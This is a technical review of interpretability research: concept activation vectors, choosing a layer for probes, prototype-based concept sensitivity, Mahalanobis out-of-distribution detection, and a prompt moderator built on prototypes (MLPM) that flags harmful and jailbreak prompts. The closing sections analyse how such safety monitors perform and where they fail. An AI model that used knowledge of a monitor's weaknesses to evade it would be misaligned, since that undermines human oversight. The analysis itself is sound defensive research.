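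*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) describes a sharper division. In sufficiently deep image classifiers, the early layers make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, which the paper calls the tunnel, compress the activations and add little to accuracy. A probe at the start of the tunnel does about as well as one at its end on the network's own task, and better on images unlike the training data.

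In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that the tunnel effect isn't universal, and that training on high-resolution images with many classes greatly reduces the compression. The effect also requires spare depth, so Gupta and colleagues' small digit network may have no tunnel.

### Evidence for the middle layers

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of several language models on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark of text embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts). The tasks included classifying, clustering and ranking texts. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are transformers that predict the next token; BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words; and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final hidden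 layer. The average gains ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

Picking the best of many layers after seeing the results exaggerates the gain. Suppose 24 layers are equally good and each layer's score varies independently by about 1 point due to chance. The best of the first 23 will then beat the last by about 2 points on average. Chance could therefore explain the smallest gains, but not a gain of 16 points or why the best layer is repeatedly near the middle.

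The pattern fits the prediction of a rise and a fall, but Skean and colleagues' measurements complicate the explanation. They measured compression by entropy,

S = −Σ p_i log p_i,

where p_i is the share of the activations' total squared length that lies along the i-th principal direction. If the activations spread equally over two directions, S is 0.69. If 99% lies along one direction, S is only 0.06. In models that predict the next token, this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers, so the layers that work best are also highly compressed. This doesn't fit a simple account in which the middle layers keep everything and the last layers compress it. Skean and colleagues suggest instead that the middle layers have removed low-level noise but kept what distinguishes one text from another, while the last layer specialises in the training objective.

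In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) looked at single tokens, which in an image are small patches. One of their datasets consists of photographs with labelled surfaces. At each layer, they set a threshold on the concept score that only 2% of tokens from pictures without the concept exceed, then measured the share of the concept's own tokens that exceed it. A layer with no signal would give 2%. The share grew with depth, levelled off in the middle layers and peaked at about 40% on average. They cite earlier work for a fall in the final layers.

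They also offer a mathematical explanation for the rise. Suppose an attention head looks for a concept and adds what it finds back along the same direction. If s_i is the concept score of token i, one layer changes it to

s_i + λ Σ_j α_ij s_j,

where λ is the strength of the head and the attention weights α_ij are the softmax, over j, of γ s_i s_j. With λ = 0.5 and γ = 1, two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 move to 2.98 and 0.50 after one layer, and to 4.47 and 1.71 after two. The gap between them grows from 2 to 2.48 and then to 2.76. But the ratio between the scores falls from about 6 after one layer to 2.6 after two, because both tokens increasingly attend to the stronger one. Such a head therefore first makes strong tokens stand out and later makes all the tokens look alike. Real layers contain many other heads, so the calculation shows how a signal could rise and fade but doesn't locate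 the peak.

Even at the best layer, about 60% of the concept's tokens didn't stand out from the background, so the choice of token can matter as much as the choice of layer. Goldberg and colleagues used Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model that handles both images and text, to detect concepts in everyday photographs. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the last token scored 0.36, the average over all tokens scored 0.67, and the most strongly activated tokens scored 0.83.

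Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, asked which layer best predicts a model's mistakes. To predict whether a model can give the birth year of the author of *1984*, they ran two simpler queries, one for the author of *1984* and one for the birth year of George Orwell. They then computed the cosine similarity between the last-token activations of the two queries. They expected the model to fail more often on the combined question when the activations pointed in similar directions, because the two pieces of information would then interfere with each other.

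On held-out questions, this interference score predicted mistakes better than chance in all three models that Lu and colleagues tested. The score was most predictive at layer 13 of 27 for Llama-3.2-3B, typically at layer 12 of 27 for recalling facts in other languages, and at layer 5 of 10 for small networks trained on artificial commands. They conclude that middle layers work best, perhaps because the two concepts must be present together there and still be distinguishable, though they call this explanation suggestive.

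The larger models that Lu and colleagues tested fit the conclusion less well. They selected layer 19 of 32 in OLMo-7B and layer 37 of 48 in Qwen2.5-14B, which is about three quarters of the way through. The result also depended on how they prepared the activations, which form large clusters by type of prompt. When they didn't first subtract each cluster's mean, the interference score for Llama was no better than the baseline at finding failures. It scored 0.778 on a measure that summarises all thresholds, and the baseline scored 0.784. A layer can therefore look uninformative because of a large, irrelevant pattern that is easy to remove.

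### Evidence against a best layer in the middle

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, found that some concepts are about equally easy to detect at every depth. They studied 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions, in four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each concept they chose 50 words, gave the model one word at a time and recorded only whether each coordinate of the activation was positive or negative. If a coordinate is positive for a share p of the concept's words and a share q of the whole vocabulary, its score is

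(1 + |p − q|) / 2.

A coordinate that is positive for 90% of animal words and 20% of the vocabulary scores 0.85. The average score stayed between 0.848 and 0.915 across all layers of all four models, and 98% to 100% of the concepts were detectable at every depth. Random sets of 50 words rarely scored above 0.65.

This is strong evidence against the idea that concepts in general become readable only in the middle layers and fade afterwards. However, single words are an easy case. Nalagatla and colleagues could already detect the concepts almost perfectly in the starting vectors that the model looks up, so the model doesn't have to compute that a dog is an animal. A concept that depends on several words together, such as sarcasm, could behave differently.

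Detection scores for whole prompts rose moderately from the early layers to the best layer. On a set of prompts labelled for toxicity, a detector that counts signs scored 0.80 to 0.89 at 12% to 17% of the depth of eight models, and 0.90 to 0.93 at its best layer. Specific answers became readable much later. For the prompt "the capital of France is", the vocabulary words closest to the last token's activation included "capital" and "city" by 12% of the depth, and "London", "Madrid" and "Paris" by 38%. "Paris" became dominant only at about 75%.

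Nalagatla and colleagues also tested whether the early layers matter for the answer. They corrupted the subject of a prompt, such as "France", and then restored only the signs of its original activation at one early layer. This recovered a median of 94% to 100% of the lost probability of the right answer. They take this as evidence that the answer is present early. A more cautious reading is that the signs identify the subject, which later layers then use to retrieve the answer.

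Reversing the signs that identify a concept lowered the logits of its words, but pushing the activation further towards those signs didn't raise them. How well a coordinate reveals a concept was almost unrelated to how well it produces the concept (rank correlation 0.01 to 0.11). A layer where a concept is easy to detect may therefore be a poor place to strengthen it, at least along the same coordinates.

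Palit and colleagues raise a different objection, that a probe may succeed at layer 20 because layer 5 computed the concept and the residual stream carried it forward. To find where the model forms a concept, they looked for the layer at which the concept's score rose most from the previous layer. In Gemma-2-2B this was layer 14 for truthfulness, 15 for reasoning, 21 for sentiment and 22 for toxicity.

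The distinction is sound, but this way of measuring it is doubtful. Palit and colleagues' probes could detect toxicity in early layers, and two features in the very first layer accounted for much of the probe's confidence, so layer 22 is very unlikely to be where the model first computes it. The score is a dot product, so it also grows when activations become longer without changing direction. They also considered only layers where the probe's accuracy was already within a few points of its peak, which excludes any layer where the concept starts to form but is still hard to read. Finding that layer would require interventions at each depth.

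### The case for the last convolutional layer

Gupta and colleagues write that the last convolutional layer is "proven to learn concepts better than other layers", citing a 2020 paper by Akula, Wang and Zhu on explaining image classifiers through concepts. They also describe that paper as taking its explanations from the last convolutional layers. Proving that one layer learns concepts better than the others would require running the same test at several depths, not just using that layer successfully.

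Their own experiments don't test this. They say the method could work at any layer but report prototype results only for the last convolutional one. When they compare different gradients, they change the quantity they differentiate but not the layer. The label "last" is slightly inaccurate, because in their face classifier, a standard network called ResNet18, they used layer4.1.conv1, which has one more convolutional layer after it.

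They also justify their choice by saying that deep layers represent abstract, class-level features and shallow layers represent simple ones. Liu and Arık's clusters support this, since they followed colour and outline early in a network and subdivisions of classes late. This is a plausible reason to look for age in a late layer of the face classifier. But colour is a simple feature, so by the same reasoning a shallower layer might have suited the coloured digits better. That network has only two convolutional layers, so comparing layers would have taken little work.

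The last convolutional layer was still a reasonable choice. It has a spatial layout and comes before the fully connected layers that lead to the class scores. The method improved the models there, but the results don't show that this layer is the best one to use.

### Choosing a layer

In a classifier with few classes, properties irrelevant to the label are probably easier to read from some intermediate layer than from the output. The class label usually becomes easier to read with depth, as Alain and Bengio found with their probes. In language models, an intermediate layer often represents whole texts better than the final hidden layer, though the best depth varies and simple word-level concepts are readable at every layer. The evidence supports no general rule about where concepts form or where they most influence the output.

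A researcher therefore has to choose the layer for each model, concept and purpose. Lu and colleagues set a good example by choosing it on 10% of their data and then keeping it fixed for the final test. A fuller procedure would be:

1. Decide which meaning of signal strength the purpose requires. Monitoring inputs requires readability, sorting inputs by their nearest prototype requires separation, and changing a model's behaviour requires influence.
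2. Divide the data into three parts, one for fitting the probes or prototypes, one for comparing layers and one for the final test. Near-duplicates, such as sentences from the same template, should all go into the same part.
3. Fit the same method at every candidate layer, with the same scaling and the same choice of tokens. Include the final hidden layer and the output, since the claim is about them.
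4. Add a baseline. For a probe this can be accuracy on random labels. For influence it can be the effect of an equally large nudge in a random direction.
5. Pick a layer, run the final test once, and publish the results for all the layers. If several layers are within the margin of error, the data don't identify a best one.

To compare layers, researchers also need data that separates the concept from the class. If every held-out zero is red, a probe for "red" and a probe for "zero" can get identical scores at every layer, and the comparison can't show which property the layer carries. Gupta and colleagues used flat patches of colour as concept examples, which removes the digit's shape. A stricter comparison would add zeros in other colours and other digits in red. Retraining can move a concept to a different layer, so researchers should repeat the comparison after changing the model.

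## Measuring concept sensitivity inside the network

Gupta and colleagues measure concept sensitivity at an intermediate layer, against the prototypes of an input's class. Their measure takes little compute, but it differs from TCAV in what it measures and can be zero for a concept that a model relies on completely.

### From the output loss to the prototype loss

At the output, Gupta and colleagues start from the directional derivative ∇L_o(f_l(x)) · v_C, where L_o is the ordinary training loss and v_C is the CAV. This number depends on the length of the gradient as well as its direction. If the model classifies an input confidently and correctly, the loss barely responds to any nudge, and the derivative is small for every concept. Their concept loss keeps only the angle:

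L_C(x) = |cos(∇L_o(f_l(x)), v_C)|.

L_C is 1 when the gradient runs along the CAV in either direction and 0 when the two are at right angles. It uses the absolute value of the cosine because minimising the signed cosine would push it towards −1 and give the model the opposite bias. Training to make a model more sensitive to a concept minimises 1 − L_C instead.

To measure sensitivity at an intermediate layer, they replace L_o in this formula with the prototype loss

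L_p(x) = (1/K) Σ_k ‖f_l(x) − P_k‖²,

where P_1, …, P_K are the k-means centroids of the class to which x belongs. The formula contains no prototypes of other classes. In the toy class, whose centroids are (2, 1) and (8, 5), the member (3, 2) has squared distances of 2 and 34 from them, so its L_p is 18.

### The gradient points away from a single centre

A short derivation from the published formula shows what the gradient amounts to. It holds the prototypes fixed, which is accurate between updates. The gradient of ‖f_l(x) − P_k‖² with respect to the activation is 2(f_l(x) − P_k). Averaging over the K centroids gives

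∇L_p = 2(f_l(x) − P̄), with P̄ = (1/K) Σ_k P_k.

P̄ is the unweighted mean of the centroids. The loss itself splits in the same way:

L_p(x) = ‖f_l(x) − P̄‖² + (1/K) Σ_k ‖P_k − P̄‖².

The last term is the same for every member of the class, so it doesn't affect the gradient. For (3, 2), P̄ is (5, 3) and the two terms are 5 and 13.

The gradient at (3, 2) is therefore (−4, −2). If the CAV is (1, 0), the cosine is −4/√20, or −0.89, and L_C is 0.89. As a check, moving the activation 0.1 to the right lowers L_p from 18 to 17.61, close to the change of −0.4 predicted by the gradient.

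The number of clusters, K, can affect the gradient only through P̄, because the concept loss uses only the average of the cluster centroids, however distinct the clusters are. The centroids count equally, so a larger K can only shift this average away from the class mean, towards the small clusters. In the toy class, L_C for (3, 2) is 0.95 measured from the class mean and 0.89 measured from P̄. When Gupta and colleagues tried different values of K, they were in effect tuning the position of one point per class.

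That point may lie where the class has no members, as (5, 3) does in the toy class. A loss based only on the nearest centroid would avoid this. The centroid nearest to (3, 2) is (2, 1), which gives a gradient of (2, 2) and a cosine with the same CAV of 0.71, now positive. A step to the right therefore makes (3, 2) less typical of its class under this loss, but more typical under L_p, because the step brings it closer to the gap between the groups. The absolute value in L_C removes this difference in sign, so the sensitivity is fairly high under both losses.

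It is also unclear whether the distances are squared. On their conference poster, Gupta and colleagues describe the prototype loss as the "avg L2 distance" from the class centres, which normally means the distance without the square. Without the square, the gradient would be the average of K unit vectors, each pointing away from a centroid, and would no longer reduce to a single centre. For (3, 2), L_C along (1, 0) would be 0.62. Along the vertical direction (0, 1), the cosine would change from −0.45 to 0.79.

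The poster may be loosely worded, because the paper also calls another squared error an "L2 loss". Gupta and colleagues write in the README of their released code that L_p defines the concept loss, but they give no formula. Anyone who reuses the code should check the loss function before relying on the simplification above.

### Distance from the class centre and the prediction

TCAV tests how a nudge changes a class logit, while the prototype version tests how it changes the activation's distance from the centre of its class. The gradient of this distance is parallel to f_l(x) − P̄, so the square of L_C is the share of an input's squared distance from the centre that lies along the CAV. For (3, 2), that share is 4/5. When L_C is high, the input differs from the centre of its class mainly in the concept.

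This calculation doesn't use the layers after l. Replacing all their weights with random numbers would leave L_C the same for every input, as long as the CAV and the prototypes didn't change. L_C therefore cannot show that the network uses the concept to make its prediction.

Using the prototype loss instead of the output loss makes training simpler. The gradient of the output loss at layer l depends on all the later layers, so reducing a concept loss based on it requires second derivatives through those layers. The gradient of the prototype loss has the explicit form 2(f_l(x) − P̄), so first derivatives through the layers up to l are enough.

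Gupta and colleagues say that they want to measure how changes in one intermediate layer affect another, but their formula uses the same layer for the activation and the prototypes. A version that fits the description would nudge the activation at layer l and compute the prototype loss at a later layer m. By the chain rule, its gradient would be

2Jᵀ(f_m(x) − P̄_m),

where P̄_m is the class centre at layer m and the matrix J contains the rate at which each number in layer m changes with each number in layer l. This version would take account of the layers between l and m, at the cost of bringing back second derivatives through them. It would still ignore everything after m.

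A class-wide summary also needs more care than in TCAV, which can count positive values because each one means that moving in the concept's direction raises the class logit. With the prototype loss, the sign only shows which side of the centre an input is on. In the toy class, the four members on the left have negative values along (1, 0) and the two on the right have positive ones. If the centre is the class mean, the signed derivatives average zero for every concept, because deviations from a mean cancel. The absolute cosines don't cancel, and they average 0.81 in the toy class.

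Whether 0.81 is high depends on the number of dimensions. The absolute cosine between a random direction and any fixed vector averages 0.64 in two dimensions, but only about 0.04 in 500. A value of 0.2 would therefore be unremarkable in the toy class and far above chance in a 500-dimensional layer. Real activations don't spread evenly in all directions, so a better baseline is the L_C of CAVs built from random sets of examples, like those Kim and colleagues used to test TCAV scores.

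Finally, the cosine ignores the size of the deviation. Inputs 0.01 and 10 away from the centre along the CAV both score 1. At the centre, the gradient is zero and the cosine is undefined, so for inputs very close to it, a tiny change in the activation can move L_C anywhere between 0 and 1. Reporting the average of |(f_l(x) − P̄) · v_C| alongside L_C would show whether a high cosine corresponds to an appreciable deviation.

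### When every member has the same colour

The most serious limitation appears when all members of a class share the concept to the same degree. For example, a layer might produce two activations for each digit, one for colour and one for stroke thickness. Every zero is red, with a colour activation of 5, and every one is green, with a colour activation of −5. In each class, half the digits have a thickness activation of 1 and half have a thickness activation of −1. The rest of the network computes the logit for "zero" by doubling the colour activation and ignoring thickness.

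Colour separates the two classes completely and determines every prediction. For any K, every centroid of the zeros has a colour value of exactly 5, and so does P̄. The deviation f_l(x) − P̄ therefore has no colour component, so L_C for colour is zero for every image. L_C for thickness is 1, although thickness does not affect the network's predictions.

| Measure | Colour | Thickness |
|---|---|---|
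| L_C, using the prototype loss | 0 | 1 |
| Absolute cosine, using the logit for "zero" | 1 | 0 |
| Distance between the class means | 10 | 0 |

Making the data less biased increases the measured sensitivity to colour. This example uses ten of these zeros, five thick and five thin, and assumes that the layer keeps representing colour in the same way. With K = 1, the average L_C for colour rises from 0 to 0.74 if one zero is green and to 0.98 if five are. With K = 2, a single green zero raises it to 0.98, because that zero forms its own cluster and moves P̄ halfway to green. So L_C is lowest when colour predicts the label perfectly and close to its maximum when half the zeros are green, as they would be if colour were unrelated to the label.

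This contradicts the expectation behind the measure, stated by Gupta and colleagues, that the gradient of L_p will lie along a concept's CAV if the model is biased towards that concept. That would be true of a model whose classes vary mainly in the concept. But a property that predicts a class well varies little within that class, so a strong shortcut tends to produce the reverse.

ColorMNIST, where each training digit has one colour, comes close to the thought experiment. The match isn't exact, because a thick red zero has more red pixels than a thin one, and its activation may extend further along a CAV for red. But that variation comes from the amount of ink, so we can learn little from it about whether the network would classify a green zero as a zero. BFFHQ, the set of faces used to train a gender classifier, matches less closely, because it consists of young women and old men, and people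 within each group still differ in age.

Retraining with this concept loss improved accuracy on recoloured digits, so the loss can be useful for training even where it measures bias poorly.

### Measuring the difference between classes

To detect the colour shortcut, a researcher has to compare classes with each other. A simple way is to measure the distance between two class means along the CAV and divide it by the typical spread within the classes:

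d = |(μ_a − μ_b) · v_C| / s,

where μ_a and μ_b are the means of the two classes and s is the standard deviation within them along v_C. In the thought experiment, the distance is 10 and the spread is zero, so d is infinite. If the colour activations varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, d would be 20. For thickness, it is zero.

A large d shows that colour separates the classes at layer l, but later layers might still ignore it. An intervention can settle this. The researcher replaces the colour component of a zero with the average colour component of the ones,

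f_l(x) + ((μ_one − μ_zero) · v_C) v_C,

and runs the remaining layers on the result. In the example, this moves (5, 1) to (−5, 1), and the logit for "zero" falls from 10 to −10. If the logit hardly changed, the network would be relying on something else. The directional derivative of the logit is a cheaper alternative, but it describes only a very small nudge, and changing red to green may take a large one.

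Measures at the output also depend on choosing the right concept. Before the classifier for coloured digits was retrained, it got almost every digit wrong when Gupta and colleagues reversed the colours. Yet its TCAV score for colour was only 0.52, which suggests that colour had no consistent effect.

The likely reason is that the examples defining the concept contrasted flat patches of many colours with white shapes on a black background. The resulting CAV points towards "coloured" in general. The other digits are coloured too, so there is no reason why making a red zero more coloured should favour "zero". A CAV that separates red from green would better test whether the network classifies digits by their colour.

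### Errors in the concept direction

All these measures depend on the CAV, so an error in its direction affects every one of them. Most CAVs are the weights of a linear classifier. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) show that these weights can point well away from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. They build on brain-imaging work by Haufe and colleagues (2014). A linear classifier is trained to separate two sets of examples as well as possible, and some of its weights may serve only to cancel noise.

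One of their toy experiments shows how this happens. The concept adds 1 to the first coordinate of an activation and nothing to the second, so its true direction is (1, 0). Each coordinate has independent noise with variance σ². A further source of noise moves every activation back and forth along the direction (sin α, cos α). Among weight vectors of the form (1, w₂), the one that leaves the least noise in the classifier's score has

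w₂ = −sin α cos α / (σ² + cos² α).

With α = 45° and σ² = 0.25, w₂ is −0.67. The shared noise raises and lowers both coordinates together, so subtracting part of the second from the first removes some of the noise. This makes (1, −0.67) a better classifier than (1, 0), although it points 34° away from the concept. If an input deviates from its class centre only in the second coordinate, its true L_C is zero, but the L_C computed with the tilted CAV is 0.55.

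The scale of a layer's features can cause a larger error. Suppose two coordinates separate the concept equally well, so the difference between the means is (1, 1) and a logistic regression gives weights in the same direction. If the first coordinate is multiplied by ten, the difference between the means becomes (10, 1), but the weights become proportional to (0.1, 1), because a smaller weight on larger numbers has the same effect. The two directions are then 79° apart.

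Pahde and colleagues instead recommend a pattern-based CAV, which is found by predicting each coordinate of the activation from the concept label, rather than the label from the activations. For two sets of examples, this gives the difference between their mean activations, as in the simple method that Wenkmann and Garreau describe. This CAV follows changes of scale correctly, and noise that is independent of the concept averages out as the number of examples grows.

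One experiment compared pattern-based concept activation vectors (CAVs) with CAVs from a support vector machine, using images where the concept could be added or removed. The concepts were timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, added brightness in X-rays of hands, and the parts of computer-generated birds. For each image, the activation with the concept minus the activation without it gave the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a standard image classifier, pattern-based CAVs matched these directions more closely, although the support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Rescaling the activations before fitting improved the classifier-based CAVs, but the pattern-based CAVs still matched more closely.

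The error can also change the outcome of a sensitivity test. In the bird images, only one part, such as the beak or the wings, identified each class, and the other parts were random. A network that classified the birds correctly had to use that part, so the part's TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in two image classifiers, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. Classifier-based CAVs gave scores closer to 0.5, and for some birds defined by their wings, the wings appeared to count against the correct class in VGG16. In ResNet18, every kind of CAV gave the most extreme score.

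A difference of means removes noise only if the noise is unrelated to the concept, but many properties occur together. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out that CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" are often similar in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, because beards and neckties are both common in pictures of men.

For example, suppose a beard adds (1, 0) to an activation and a necktie adds (0, 1), and that 80% of people with beards wear neckties but 20% of people without beards do. The difference of means for "beard" is then (1, 0.6).

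This CAV leans 31° away from "beard" and towards "necktie". Without noise, a support vector machine would do better, because the first coordinate alone separates the two sets and the best boundary gives a CAV of exactly (1, 0). So neither way of building a CAV is always more accurate. Comparing pictures that differ only in the concept, as Pahde and colleagues did with their timestamps, avoids the problem when such pairs are available.

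Gupta and colleagues fit their CAVs with logistic regression, so the kind of tilt Pahde and colleagues describe can affect their measure. They keep a CAV only if its classifier is more than 70% accurate, a check they used in place of repeated statistical tests, which took too long during training. This filter rejects concepts the layer doesn't represent, but a CAV can pass it and still point in the wrong direction.

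They were more concerned that a biased model may itself confuse the concept with the class. To check this, they built a CAV for red in the digit classifier and measured its cosine similarity with the activations of different images. Red patches scored −0.023 and red zeros −0.019. In DINO, a much larger model trained on many unlabelled images, red patches scored 0.084 and red zeros −0.013. They concluded that the small model confuses red with red zeros.

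The figures for the small model are weak evidence of that, since they differ by only 0.004. Cosines with raw activations also depend on where the origin lies, whereas a classifier can place its boundary anywhere. A CAV can therefore separate red patches from other patches perfectly even if its cosine with both is close to zero.

To fix this, they build the CAV in DINO and train a small network to translate it into the small model's activation space. After translation, the score for red patches was 0.287. However, the translation adds its own error. On the coloured digits, its mean squared error was still 5 after training, down from 11.

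A CAV can also go out of date as a model changes. In one run on the coloured digits, Gupta and colleagues recomputed the CAV after 200 training steps. The concept loss had fallen from 105.98 to 9.51, and with the new CAV it jumped to 20.61. These values can't be plain cosines, which never exceed 1. The plotted loss probably sums over their usual batch of 32 images and multiplies by their usual weight of about 20, or uses some other scaling, because neither step alone could produce a value of 105.98. If the scaling stayed the same throughout, the loss had fallen by 91% when measured with the old CAV but by only 81% with the new one. Part of the apparent improvement came from activations moving away from an outdated direction.

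## Detecting unusual or harmful inputs by distance to prototypes

Distance to a class prototype can help a monitor detect harmful or unfamiliar inputs, even though it is poor evidence of what a model relies on. The monitor can assign each input to the class with the nearest prototype or flag inputs that are far from every prototype.

### Nearest-mean classification and Mahalanobis distance

A nearest-mean classifier computes the mean activation of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the closest mean. The predicted class depends on how the classifier measures distance. Suppose two classes have means (0, 0) and (2, 1), and within each class the first coordinate has a variance of 4 and the second 0.25. A new input with activation (2, 0) is an ordinary distance of 2 from the first mean and 1 from the second, so a classifier using ordinary distance picks the second class.

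This ignores how much the classes vary. A difference of 2 in the first coordinate is only one standard deviation, but a difference of 1 in the second coordinate is two. The Mahalanobis distance takes the spread into account:

d(f, μ) = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where f is the activation, μ the class mean and Σ the covariance matrix. When the coordinates vary independently, as they do here, the formula divides each squared difference by the variance of its coordinate. The squared distance from (2, 0) is 2²/4 = 1 to the first mean and 1²/0.25 = 4 to the second. The Mahalanobis distances are therefore 1 and 2, and the classifier now picks the first class.

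If each class is a Gaussian cloud with this covariance and the classes are equally common, the distances also give a probability for each class c:

P(c | f) = exp(−d_c²/2) / Σ_j exp(−d_j²/2).

For (2, 0), the first class has a probability of 0.82 and the second 0.18.

This classifier is a linear probe in another form. When the classes share one covariance matrix, the term fᵀΣ⁻¹f appears in every squared distance and cancels when the classifier compares two of them. What remains is linear in f:

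½(d_1² − d_2²) = w · f + b, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ_2 − μ_1) and b = ½(μ_1ᵀΣ⁻¹μ_1 − μ_2ᵀΣ⁻¹μ_2).

The classifier picks the second class when the score is positive. The probe's weights are the inverse covariance matrix times the difference between the class means. In the example, w is (0.5, 4) and b is −2.5, so the point (2, 0) scores −1.5, which the logistic function turns into the same 0.18. If each class had its own covariance matrix, the quadratic terms would not cancel and the boundary would be curved.

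The weights point 56° away from (2, 1), the difference of the means. Pahde and colleagues warned of this kind of tilt in classifier-based CAVs.

Comparing distances can't reveal that an input belongs to neither class. An input at (−20, 0) is far from both class means, at Mahalanobis distances of 10 and 11.2, yet the formula gives the first class a probability above 0.99999. To detect such inputs, a monitor has to check how large the smallest distance is. A linear probe can compare the distances but can't do this check, because the distance grows in every direction from the mean.

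### Out-of-distribution detection and its failures

Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the smallest Mahalanobis distance as a way to recognise inputs unlike a network's training data. Their procedure has five steps:

1. At each layer, compute the mean activation of every class and one covariance matrix for all the classes.
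2. Find the class whose mean is closest to the new input's activation.
3. Change the input slightly in the direction that reduces this distance.
4. Measure the distances again. The layer's confidence score is minus the smallest squared distance.
5. Combine the scores of all the layers, using weights from a logistic regression.

The method assumes that each class has a Gaussian distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that Lee and colleagues tested this by classifying images by Mahalanobis distance instead of the network's softmax, with comparable or better results. This is good evidence that the means and the covariance matrix separate the known classes, but weaker evidence about the shape of the distributions far from their means, which matters more for detecting outliers.

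*Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that real activations violate the assumption, because their lengths are distributed differently from those of samples from the fitted Gaussians. Length was a strong confounder and made detection worse. Suppose a class has its mean at (10, 0) and a variance of 1 in both directions. A member with an unusually long activation, (15, 0), is 5 from the mean, while an unfamiliar input at (7, 3) is only 4.2 away, although it points in a different direction. If the monitor first scales every activation to length one, the mean and the long member coincide at (1, 0), and the unfamiliar input is 0.4 away.

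*Mahalanobis++* proposes this scaling as a remedy. It would hurt detection in a layer where length distinguishes familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The paper also describes an earlier variant that fits one more Gaussian to all the data together and subtracts the distance to its mean, which reduces the influence of variation unrelated to the classes.

### Moderating prompts with safe and harmful prototypes

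*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) presents the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM), which uses nearest-mean classification to stop harmful prompts before a language model answers them. The usual tool for this is a guard model, a separate language model that labels text as safe or harmful. MLPM instead uses activations that the main model already computes, which adds less than 0.001% to the computation needed to process a prompt.

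At each layer, they record the activation of the prompt's last token. They average it over safe prompts and over harmful prompts, and estimate one covariance matrix for both. The distances to the two means give a probability P_l that the prompt is harmful. The final score combines the layers:

σ(Σ_l w_l P_l),

where σ is the logistic function. When fitting the weights w_l, Chrabąszcz and colleagues penalise the sum of their absolute values. This sets many of the weights to exactly zero, so the moderator reads only some of the layers.

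The paper prints exp(d) in the formula for P_l where the method requires exp(−d²/2). For the point (2, 0) in the earlier example, the printed version gives the more distant class a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.18. The correct formula, if safe and harmful prompts are equally common, is

P_l = exp(−d_harm²/2) / (exp(−d_harm²/2) + exp(−d_safe²/2)).

The slip may not have affected the results, since negative weights w_l could compensate for it even if it was in the code. The printed formula for the final score also has no constant term, and without one, positive weights could never produce a score below 0.5.

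### How well it detects harmful prompts

Chrabąszcz and colleagues fitted MLPM on the training part of WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts, and tested it on eight benchmarks. They report F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. With activations from OLMo2-7B, MLPM averaged 90.18, compared with 88.93 for WildGuard, the best of the five guard models tested. With activations from Llama 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, it averaged 88.30, 87.55 and 85.95, below WildGuard but above the other four guard models.

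Nearly two thirds of MLPM's lead over WildGuard comes from one benchmark, ToxicChat, which consists of real queries to a chatbot. MLPM scored 76.51 on it, and WildGuard scored 70.14. WildGuard scored higher on two of the eight benchmarks.

High scores are also easier to get on benchmarks where most prompts are harmful. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain no safe prompts, so a moderator that flagged everything would score 100 on both. It would score 95 on WildJailbreak, where 2,000 of the 2,210 prompts are harmful, and would average about 71 over all eight benchmarks. MLPM's average of 90 is a clear improvement of about 19 points over flagging everything.

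MLPM rarely raised false alarms on ordinary material such as school mathematics and programming tasks, flagging about 1% of prompts for most of the instruction-tuned models. But with DeepSeek-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, it flagged 51% of the questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A moderator that works on one model therefore needs to be tested again on another, even when both have the same architecture.

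To find out which parts of the method matter, Chrabąszcz and colleagues varied the distance and the choice of layers:

| Distance | Layers | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Last | 77.17 | 77.39 | 83.61 | 74.97 |
| Ordinary | Several | 83.73 | 80.38 | 85.74 | 78.96 |
| Mahalanobis | Last | 86.25 | 84.18 | 89.44 | 85.36 |
| Mahalanobis | Several | 88.30 | 87.55 | 90.18 | 85.95 |

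Switching to Mahalanobis distance added 4 to 10 points, while using several layers with that distance added only 0.6 to 3.4. With OLMo2, the last layer alone was enough to beat WildGuard.

The Mahalanobis rule also did better than logistic regression on three of the four models when both used a single layer. Both are linear probes, so the gain comes from how the method finds its weights. MLPM's lead over other methods that read activations is harder to establish because the paper's tables contain inconsistent scores. A method by Abdelnabi and colleagues averages 87.35 on OLMo2 in one table and 89.37 in another, so MLPM leads by either 2.8 points or 0.8.

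### Layers, tokens and training data

The layer weights differed between models. MLPM relied mostly on intermediate layers in Mistral and on the final layers in OLMo2. In Llama and Qwen3, the middle layers had the largest weights, and these layers were somewhat earlier in Llama. This fits earlier evidence that the best layer depends on the model. A layer with zero weight may still contain information about harm, because the penalty encourages MLPM to keep only one of two layers that carry the same information.

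Using the last token worked 1.7 to 3.3 points better than averaging over all tokens. Goldberg and colleagues found the opposite when they looked for concepts in everyday photographs. One plausible reason is that the activations at the last token of a prompt determine how a chat model begins its answer, including whether it refuses.

MLPM needs few training examples. Its F1 across the four models ranged from 79 to 86 with 100 training prompts, from 84 to 87 with 1,000, and from 86 to 88 with 10,000. The paper's caption describes these figures as averages over all the benchmarks, but most of the results for the full training set are close to the WildGuardMix scores, so the figures probably show how well MLPM handles prompts similar to its training data.

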